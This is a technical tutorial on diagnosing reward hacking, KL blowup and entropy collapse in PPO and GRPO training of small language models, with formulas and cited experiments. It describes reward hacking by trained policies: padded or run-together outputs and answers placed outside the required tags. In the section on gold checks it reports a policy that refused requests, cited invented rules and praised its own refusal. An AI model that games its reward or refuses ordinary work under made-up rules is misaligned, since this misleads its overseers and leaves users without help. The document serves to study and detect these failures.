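# Diagnosing reward hacking, KL blowup and collapse in small-model RLHF training runs

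## How PPO and GRPO training works and what a run records

Before reinforcement learning (RL), a language model has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a large body of text. It has usually also gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate written demonstrations. In the RL stage, the model writes its own responses, a procedure scores them, and an optimizer changes the weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Two algorithms are common in published runs on small models. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematical problems, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

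Such runs tend to fail in a few recurring ways. The model may raise its score without doing the task any better (reward hacking), often by padding its answers. It may drift so far and so fast from its starting point that its text stops making sense (KL blowup, named after the KL divergence, which measures the drift). Or its choices may narrow until its samples are nearly alike and it stops exploring (entropy collapse). Telling these failures apart requires knowing what the algorithm computes at each step and which of those quantities are logged.

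### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the starting model, used to measure how far the policy has drifted. Each pass through the training loop has five steps.

1. Draw a batch of prompts and let the policy sample responses. Each sampled response is a rollout.
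2. Score every rollout. The score is the proxy reward, so named because it stands in for what the trainer actually wants.
3. Convert the scores into advantages. An advantage is the amount by which a rollout, or a single token in it, did better or worse than some baseline.
4. Take one or more gradient steps that raise the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lower that of tokens with a negative one.
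5. Discard the batch, sample a new one from the updated policy, and start again.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarizing Reddit posts. They used a million rollouts in batches of 512, or about 1,950 passes through the loop, and took four gradient steps on each batch. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses to each question and took a single step before sampling again. In both cases the policy produces its own training data, so a change in its behaviour changes the next batch. A fault that raises the score will be more common in that batch than in the last.

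### Learned rewards and verifiers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score in step 2 comes from a second neural network, the reward model. People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. Huang and colleagues minimized the usual loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big),$$

averaged over the labelled pairs. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected response, $r_\phi$ the reward model with weights $\phi$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a gap between scores into a probability. A gap of 1 corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a person would choose the first response. These predictions can be rough. On held-out pairs, many of them from unfamiliar sources, the reward models of Huang and colleagues picked the human choice 63% of the time at 1 billion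 parameters and 69% at 6.9 billion, where a coin toss would reach 50%.

The alternative is a verifier, a program that checks the response, e.g. by matching the final answer against a known one or by running unit tests on code. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) writes RLHF and RLVR as the same maximization with different reward functions. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the statistical difficulty in RLHF is that human judgment is noisy and inconsistent, while a verifier's signal is cleaner but may be positive only rarely. GRPO can use either kind of reward. *DeepSeekMath* ran it with a learned reward model, although it is now commonly used with verifiers.

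*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) presents RLVR as an attempt to prevent the hacking of reward models. Replacing the learned reward model with a program removes one source of error, but the program checks only what its author thought to check, and practitioners see the same failures with both kinds of reward. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) rewarded correct answers inside answer tags, and the model learned to give the answer early, without detailed reasoning, or to put its reasoning outside the specified tags. In *What Broke & Why*, a single author's account of verifier-based runs on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) reports a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. Huang and colleagues used a learned reward, and two of their 1B runs did well on the training objective while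 producing summaries whose words ran together without spaces. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred those summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

### The KL-penalized reward

Most RLHF runs do not maximize the reward model's score alone. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted a charge for moving away from the starting model:

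$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the proxy reward, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ gives to response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and $\beta$ is the coefficient of the penalty for drifting from it. The log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's, averaged over the policy's own samples, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference policy, or KL to reference. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural.

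Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the KL penalty. It rewards the policy for keeping its choices spread out, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, the labelers judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Implementations apply the penalty to each token and add the score once, at the end of the response, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), an earlier reproduction of the Ziegler code on GPT-2, gives an example with three response tokens. After an update, their log-probabilities differ from the reference by −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64. With $\beta = 0.15$ and a score of 0.4, the formula above yields per-token rewards of about +0.05, +0.01 and 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. The example itself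 prints the penalty with a plus sign, which would reward the model for drifting from the reference. The KL divergence is never negative, but a single token's difference can be, because it is only a one-sample estimate of the divergence.

Typical values of $\beta$ are small, such as 0.05 for Huang and colleagues and 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. For some experiments, they used a controller that raised or lowered $\beta$ by at most 2% per update to keep the KL near a target.

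### PPO: a value model and a clipped update

PPO gives every token its own advantage. For this it trains a value model $V(s_t)$, a network that predicts the total reward still to come from the state $s_t$, i.e. the prompt plus the response up to that point. The standard estimate is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l},$$

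where $r_t$ is the per-token reward just described. If the value model expects 0.5 before a token and 0.8 after it, and the token itself earns nothing, then $\delta_t = 0.3$ (with $\gamma = 1$): the outlook improved by that much. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ adds up such changes from token $t$ onwards. The discount $\gamma$ is normally 1 for language models, and $\lambda$, often 0.95, sets how much later changes count towards an earlier token.

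The policy that sampled the batch, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and the policy after a gradient step are no longer the same. PPO tracks the gap with the importance ratio of each token $a_t$ and maximizes a clipped objective:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad L^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big].$$

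$\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over tokens, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer end of that range. The value model is trained alongside the policy to minimize its squared prediction error, which the full objective subtracts with a weight $c_1$ (0.1 for Huang and colleagues). Huang and colleagues copied the value model's initial weights from the reward model. Lambert warns in *Lecture 4* of his RLHF course that bad initial value estimates make the advantages noisy and early training chaotic.

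In the original PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks with three seeds each. The average normalized score was 0.82 with clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, 0.74 with the best KL-penalty variant, and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. The policies were tiny networks that controlled joints, so the results are better evidence for clipping in general than for using 0.2 with a language model. Huang and colleagues nevertheless used that value.

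### GRPO: comparison within a group

GRPO drops the value model. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts $o_1, \dots, o_G$ for the same prompt, scores them $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and uses the group itself as the baseline:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token of rollout $i$ receives the same $\hat{A}_i$. A wrong intermediate step in a response that happens to end correctly therefore gets the same push upwards as the rest of it. The objective is

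$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1 + \dots + J_G}{G}\right], \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\big(C_{i,t} - \beta\, D_{i,t}\big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts and $T_i$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$, a divisor that has side effects on response length. $C_{i,t}$ is the same clipped minimum that PPO averages in $L^{\text{CLIP}}$, computed here from the importance ratio of token $t$ in rollout $i$ and the group advantage $\hat{A}_i$. The term $D_{i,t}$ is a per-token estimate of the KL to reference. It sits in the objective as a separate term, whereas PPO folds the penalty into the reward before it computes advantages.

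If one rollout in a group of four is correct and the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25, so the correct rollout deviates from it by 0.75 and each of the others by −0.25. Dividing these deviations by the standard deviation gives the advantages, but there are two conventions for computing the standard deviation. Dividing the summed squared deviations by four before taking the square root gives 0.433, and advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. Dividing by three instead gives 0.5, and advantages of +1.5 and −0.5. Lambert writes the formula the first way, but his code calls a PyTorch function that uses the second by default, so two codebases can compute different advantages for the same group. The advantages sum to zero under either convention. A single correct rollout has a larger advantage in a larger group, about +7.9 among 64 rollouts. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and,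 as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, no gradient remains apart from the KL term.

Now follow one token from the correct rollout (+1.5) and one from a wrong rollout (−0.5) through the clipping rule with $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | 1.1 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | gradient still raises its probability |
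| +1.5 | 1.3 | 1.95 | 1.80 | 1.80 | no gradient |
| +1.5 | 0.7 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.05 | gradient raises its probability |
| −0.5 | 0.9 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 | gradient still lowers its probability |
| −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.35 | −0.40 | −0.40 | no gradient |
| −0.5 | 1.3 | −0.65 | −0.60 | −0.65 | gradient lowers its probability |

A token's gradient disappears only when its probability has already moved more than 20% in the direction its advantage favours. If the policy sampled the token with probability 0.30, the gradient disappears above 0.36 when the advantage is positive and below 0.24 when it is negative. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the token keeps its full gradient. The probability can still move past these limits, because all tokens share the same weights and updates for other tokens can change it too.

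Clipping also has no effect unless the two policies differ. Lambert points out that when a run takes one gradient step per batch, the ratios are always exactly 1 and PPO reduces to a plain policy gradient. *DeepSeekMath* uses one step per batch, so a clipped fraction of zero would be normal there.

### The logged curves

A training script writes a row of numbers at every step. Seven of them carry most of the diagnostic weight.

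| Curve | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Proxy reward | The average score of the current rollouts under the reward that training maximizes. |
| Held-out score | Quality on prompts kept out of training, ideally under a gold reward, i.e. a more trusted measure that the optimizer never sees. |
| Response length | The average number of tokens per rollout. |
| KL to reference | The distance of the policy's token probabilities from those of the reference policy, in nats per token or per response. |
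| Entropy | The average spread of the next-token distribution in nats: 0 for a certain choice, 0.69 for an even choice between two tokens. |
| Clipped fraction | The share of tokens in an update at which the clipping rule took effect. |
| Gradient norm | The overall size of the gradient that a batch produces. |

Codebases label their metrics differently. PPO scripts often plot both the reward model's raw score and that score after the KL penalty, and the two can move in opposite directions. Many also log an "approximate KL" between the current policy and the one that sampled the current batch. This value resets with each batch and is usually much smaller than the KL to reference. In the iterative form of GRPO, *DeepSeekMath* replaces the reference policy with the current policy at the start of each round, which resets the KL to reference to zero even though the policy itself has not changed.

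The held-out score takes the most resources to measure of the seven, and people skimp on it most often. Verma describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when he extended it from 36 samples to 500.

### Why small models

Small models here have roughly 0.1 to 14 billion parameters. The usual set-ups are GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 model family) or Pythia (an open family built for research) trained with PPO, and Qwen models (Alibaba's open-weight family) of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters trained with GRPO. Ziegler and colleagues did their main work on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and released code for the 124-million version. Huang and colleagues trained Pythia at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) used a GPT-2 with only 85 million parameters, which learned addition, and Verma's search agent has 4 billion.

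Many of these runs fit on one or a few GPUs, but PPO needs a lot of memory even for small models. At 7 billion parameters, Lambert counts about 14 GB each for the policy, value model, reference policy and reward model, or about 56 GB in total before counting optimizer state. GRPO with a verifier needs only the policy and reference policy, which halves that memory and helps explain its popularity on small budgets.

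Small-model runs are useful for studying failures because they are practical to repeat. Huang and colleagues trained every model size with four seeds and published the failed runs along with the successful ones. With only one 1B run, they might have seen either a working policy or a broken one, and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

Small runs take little compute, so researchers can also run ablations, changing one component while keeping the rest fixed. Hugging Face replayed recorded data from the original GPT-2 code through two implementations of the Adam optimizer that differ in how they apply one small constant. After two epochs of updates, 2.0% of tokens were clipped with PyTorch's version, compared with 0.46% with the original TensorFlow version. PyTorch's version had also moved the policy about six times as far, measured by approximate KL. Researchers could not have traced such a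 difference to the optimizer from a single full-scale run.

Results at one model size do not always carry over to another. The two Adam versions performed about equally well with the smallest GPT-2, and the more aggressive updates showed up clearly only in GPT-2 XL, at 1.5 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, reported the run-together summaries only at a smaller size, 1 billion parameters. The reward model at that size agreed with GPT-3.5 on about 40% of pairs, compared with 77% at 6.9 billion.

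## Overoptimization: when the proxy reward rises and quality falls

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward without improving the intended task, or while harming it. Huang and colleagues' run-together summaries are an example. Overoptimization is the stretch of a training run in which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) states that optimizing against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score, but quality as people judge it improves only at first and then often gets worse.

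Reward hacking can begin before overoptimization. If the policy learns a stock phrase that the reward model scores highly while its answers are still improving in other ways, the average gold reward may keep rising for a while.

### What else can look like overoptimization

A dip in the gold score may be noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) includes the answers that a small reward model picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answers were picked by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Between 10 and 100 candidates, the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell from 0.48 (a sponge) to −0.34 (a tornado). At 30,000 candidates, the gold score was 0.55 (a pothole). Anyone who stopped at 100 candidates would have diagnosed overoptimization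 from a single question. The same curves are smooth when averaged over many questions.

Overfitting to the training prompts is a different fault, and you can detect it from the proxy reward alone, because the policy's proxy score stalls or falls on held-out prompts. In overoptimization, the proxy score rises on held-out prompts too, and only the gold score falls. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) saw this second pattern in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, when they used GRPO to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against LLM judges that scored each response from 0 to 9. When the training judge scored without reasoning first, most policies eventually reached a score of 9 from it on held-out prompts, while a much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave the same policies lower and lower scores.

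The policy may also improve at one goal while getting worse at another. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with a verifier. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the types of question that were easiest for the starting model and fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. They count this as a form of reward hacking, but "trade-off" seems the better word, because the verifier was counting correct answers and the gain on easy questions was therefore real. The trade-off doesn't show up in average accuracy, so it helps to log accuracy by difficulty and to log each part of a composite reward separately.

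| Proxy on training prompts | Proxy on held-out prompts | Gold on held-out prompts | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | rises | real improvement so far |
| rises | flat or falls | flat or falls | overfitting to the training prompts |
| rises | rises | one dip, within sampling error | noise; score more prompts |
| rises | rises | falls over several checkpoints | overoptimization |
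| rises | rises | rises on one goal, falls on another | trade-off between goals |

### The founding experiment

Measuring overoptimization with human judges requires many labels. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to label pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty. Because the gold model had produced the labels, its score was the true objective by construction, and they could compute it at any point in the run.

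In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell. They plotted it against the distance from the initial policy,

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})},$$

where the KL is in nats per response, and fitted one formula for each method:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

$R$ is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two formulas, and this $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors affect quality as the policy moves away from the initial one. For best-of-n, the KL can be calculated directly as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats),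 then found that it held on new data up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, and for RL a single $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons gave a better gold score than one pass over 2,000, but four passes over the same 2,000 did not.

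Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better and gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. In this set-up, where the peak fell depended mainly on the reward model, so it is reasonable to study the peak's location with a small policy.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to responses unlike those on which the reward model was trained. A feature such as length may correlate with quality among ordinary responses but not among extreme ones. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score selects for quality and noise in proportion to their variances. With equal variances, the gold reward rises half as much as the proxy reward and keeps rising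 with further optimization.

The RL formula also fits results from methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and two related methods on Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, with GPT-4's preference for the policy's summaries as the gold score. The gold score again rose and then fell as the KL grew. The formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic in the KL, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the logarithm is not well established. The formula also fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

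### A worked peak

Take the RL formula with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, so that $R(d) = d\,(1 - 0.5\log d)$. Its slope is

$$R'(d) = 1 - 0.5\log d - 0.5 = 0.5\,(1 - \log d),$$

which is zero when $\log d = 1$, i.e. at $d = e \approx 2.72$. The KL at the peak is $e^2$, or about 7.4 nats, and the gain is $0.5e$, or about 1.36. The gain returns to zero when $\log d = 2$, at $d = e^2 \approx 7.39$, where the KL is about 55 nats.

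| KL to reference (nats per response) | $d$ | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 1.23 |
| 25 | 5.00 | 0.98 |
| 36 | 6.00 | 0.62 |
| 55 | 7.39 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 8.00 | −0.32 |

The policy keeps at least 90% of the best available gain anywhere between 4 and 16 nats, so missing the exact peak sacrifices little of it. Most of the gain comes early, with 1.00 of the 1.36 in the first nat.

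These constants are illustrative, and a real run needs its own. In general, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, which is very sensitive to the ratio $\alpha/\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to about 20. A KL limit copied from another team's run, with a different reward model and amount of data, may therefore be wrong by a factor of three or more. For best-of-n, which has its own constants, the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$.

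### Does a KL penalty prevent overoptimization?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the standard reason for adding a KL penalty, which is that the policy may otherwise exploit errors in the reward model. Gao and colleagues tested this by varying the penalty coefficient with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold scores followed the same curve against KL whatever the coefficient. Runs with a stronger penalty settled at a lower KL and so stopped earlier on the curve. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not improve the gold score, so it widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues called the penalty's effect on the gold score "akin to early stopping" and warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

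*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the proxy reward into true utility plus an error, and analyzes theoretically how much a policy can gain from the error alone while its KL stays small. The answer depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

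Suppose that under the starting model the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$, which is heavy-tailed. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time gains at least 10 in average reward, at a KL of only about 0.15 nats. If it instead produces errors above one million, once in 100,000 responses, it again gains at least 10, and the KL is about 0.0003 nats. In both cases, nearly all its responses are as good as before. If the chance of an error above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, which is light-tailed, the same gain requires a KL of about 10 nats at either threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that with heavy-tailed error, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward at a KL near zero with no more utility than the starting model. They also prove that when the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, weakening the KL penalty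 lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high utility.

They then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and mostly found light ones. The 7B model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have drifted by about 13 nats and gained less than 0.03 in reward.

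The catastrophic case is possible, but these reward models show little sign of it, and it is not needed to explain the usual failure. Kwa and colleagues suggest that policies overoptimized Gao's reward models because error and utility were not independent, so responses with large errors also tended to be worse. In the runs of Liu and colleagues, the judges' scores could not exceed 9, which rules out a heavy tail, yet every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge had overoptimized by the end. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent this.

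The penalty helps by slowing the policy's movement along the curve. If a run would pass its peak within a few hundred steps, a penalty that holds it near the peak keeps the policy from degrading. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this a last-resort hedge, because it limits how far the policy can move but doesn't fix the faulty proxy. How well the hedge works also depends on the coefficient. On the worked curve, a penalty that lets the run settle at 25 nats loses more than a quarter of the best gain, and so does one that holds it at 1 nat.

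Ackermann and colleagues have evidence that the penalty does more than stop a run early. They compared several forms of regularization on Qwen 2.5 models trained on general instructions. They stopped every run early based on its win rate, the share of comparisons in which a GPT-4.1 Nano judge chose the policy's response over a reference response.

| Model size | Before RL | RL without penalty | RL with KL penalty | RL with gradient regularization |
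|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

If the penalty only stopped runs early, the second and third columns of results should be about equal. The penalized runs did get more attempts at a good result, because the penalty strength was tuned at each size, but the columns differ at all three sizes. Gradient regularization, which penalizes the size of the gradient instead of the distance from the reference policy, did better still.

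In the same work, the penalty helped or hurt depending on the reward. With a small LLM judging grade-school math, the 1.5B model ended at 1.9% accuracy without the penalty and 55.5% with it. With a rule-based verifier, the 0.5B model reached 52.1% without the penalty and 44.2% with it. The verifier has few errors for the policy to exploit, so keeping the policy close to its starting point only lowers accuracy.

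The gold score is not always a function of KL alone, either. Ackermann and colleagues periodically replaced the reference policy with the current policy while training Pythia 1B to summarize. This gave a higher gold score at a given KL from the initial model than any fixed penalty coefficient that they tried. The win rate under the gold model was 78.1%, compared with 62.2% with the ordinary penalty. In theory, several resets should lead to the same optimal policy as one weaker penalty, so they attribute the difference to the path that training takes. Gao's finding therefore applies to varying the strength of a fixed penalty, and other changes to training can give a higher gold score at the same KL.

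A KL penalty is worth trying when the reward is a learned model or a judge, but it does not replace a gold check. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that early stopping guided by a reward-hacking detector beat a KL penalty on Llama 2 7B, as judged by GPT-4.

### How much KL the preference data supports

Gao and colleagues never found a clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ the KL budget in nats, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

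$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}.$$

The reasoning treats training as choosing the best of many random draws. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. A KL budget of $K$ nats allows a choice among roughly $e^K$ responses, which limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data imposes a second limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which only a fraction $p$ is relevant to any one prompt, and the reward model has no information about the rest. Together,

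$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\big(K,\ \log(1+2pM)\big)}.$$

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should scale with $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. With 100,000 comparisons and $p$ at 1%, $\log(pM)$ is 6.9 nats, and the largest gain the data allows is about 3.9 standard deviations. With ten times as many comparisons, these figures rise only to 9.2 nats and about 4.5 standard deviations.

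The tests of the law used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the 0.6B proxy with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. Plain $\log M$ did about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the 1.7B and 4B proxies with noiseless labels, the tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$.

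For PPO or GRPO runs, the formula is useful for deciding how to change the budget, but it cannot give a stopping point because the fraction $p$ is unknown in practice. The fits are to the height of the peak, so they support the budget rule only indirectly. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted sampled responses rather than training a policy with RL, and Gao and colleagues had found that RL needs far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization. Gao's curve is still the better description of the fall in quality, because the formula levels off once $K$ exceeds $\log M$.

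The other way to use more data is to collect new comparisons from the current policy. Under Gao's formula, splitting a run into $k$ rounds with a new reward model each time adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold reward, if the constants stay the same and the distances add up. In the worked example, two rounds would add about 0.94 at the old peak. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization shrank from round to round, but improvements began to level off after three rounds.

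### Running a gold check on a small budget

The gold score can come from a stronger reward model, a larger LLM judge or a few human raters. Ackermann and colleagues used an open reward model with 8 billion parameters as gold for policies with 0.5 to 2.8 billion. A model of that size takes about 16 GB in 16-bit precision, and it can score saved responses after the run, when the policy no longer occupies the GPU. They also relabelled the preference data with this model before training the proxy, as Gao had done, which makes the gold score the true objective by definition. With human preference data, the gold model is only another proxy, but one the policy was not trained against.

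A workable procedure has five steps.

1. Set aside about 200 prompts before training and keep them fixed.
2. Save some 20 checkpoints, including the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues found that runs with a loose KL constraint were often at their best after a quarter of the data, so a few late checkpoints are not enough.
3. Sample one response per prompt from each checkpoint, and score it with both the proxy and the gold model.
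4. Plot both averages against $d$. Without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the step count in Gao's runs, so $d$ grows roughly in line with the steps and evenly spaced checkpoints will do.
5. Take the checkpoint with the highest gold score, or the earliest one that cannot be told apart from it.

This needs 4,000 responses, or 0.4% of the million rollouts that Huang and colleagues used for training. With 200 prompts and gold scores with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of an average is about 0.07. That is small enough to separate the peak of the worked curve from the point at 25 nats, where the gain is 0.38 lower, but hardly small enough for the point at 16 nats, where it is 0.13 lower. Comparing checkpoints prompt by prompt usually reduces the error, because hard prompts are hard for all of them. Win rates need more prompts. Near 50%, their standard error is 3.5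 percentage points with 200 prompts, 1.6 with 1,000, and about 8 with the 36 samples of Verma's first evaluation.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest gold score also inflates the estimate of its quality. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and the errors in their scores were independent, the top score would still be about 0.13 too high. Scoring the chosen checkpoint once on a second set of prompts gives an unbiased estimate.

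Someone should also read the responses. When Liu and colleagues switched to training policies with judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold score kept rising, and rose much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. They inspected 100 outputs from one of these policies and found that it consistently refused the request, cited an invented rule against it and praised its own refusal. GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment, also rated this policy highly, so using it as a second automatic judge would not have caught the problem.

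## Length exploitation

Responses often get longer during RL. This can be an improvement, because a hard problem may need more reasoning steps. Length exploitation occurs when the extra text raises the policy's reward or weakens a penalty without improving the answers.

Responses grow during training for three main reasons, and the average-length curve looks the same for all of them. The reward model may give longer text higher scores. The loss may penalize long wrong answers less than short ones. Or the policy may have learned that longer reasoning gets more answers right. Several of these causes can act in one run, but the first doesn't apply to verifier-based runs, which have no reward model.

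| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model prefers long text | Compare rewards before and after training among responses of similar length | Most of the reward gain disappears |
| Loss penalizes long wrong answers too little | Log the lengths of correct and wrong responses separately, then repeat the run with a constant divisor in the loss | Wrong responses grow much more than correct ones, and the growth shrinks in the second run |
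| Longer reasoning is useful | Measure held-out accuracy under several token caps | Accuracy rises from checkpoint to checkpoint, mainly under the larger caps |

The token-cap test needs only one set of samples per checkpoint, generated with the largest cap. A response counts as correct under a cap of 1,000 tokens if it reached the right answer and stopped within 1,000 tokens. Suppose an early checkpoint scores 40% at 1,000 tokens and 45% at 4,000, and a later checkpoint scores 38% and 55%. The later checkpoint takes longer but solves more problems. If it scored 35% and 45% instead, it would be using more tokens for the same result.

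### Reward models that prefer long text

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is the first detailed study of length in RLHF. It covers Llama 7B trained with PPO in three settings: general question answering (WebGPT, with human preference labels), technical question answering (Stack, with labels derived from upvotes) and dialogue (RLCD, with synthetic labels).

Their length-bin test sorts responses into bins 20 tokens wide. In each bin, it subtracts the starting model's average reward from the trained policy's. It then averages these differences, weighting each bin by the number of responses from both models. The result is the part of the reward gain that a shift towards longer responses cannot explain.

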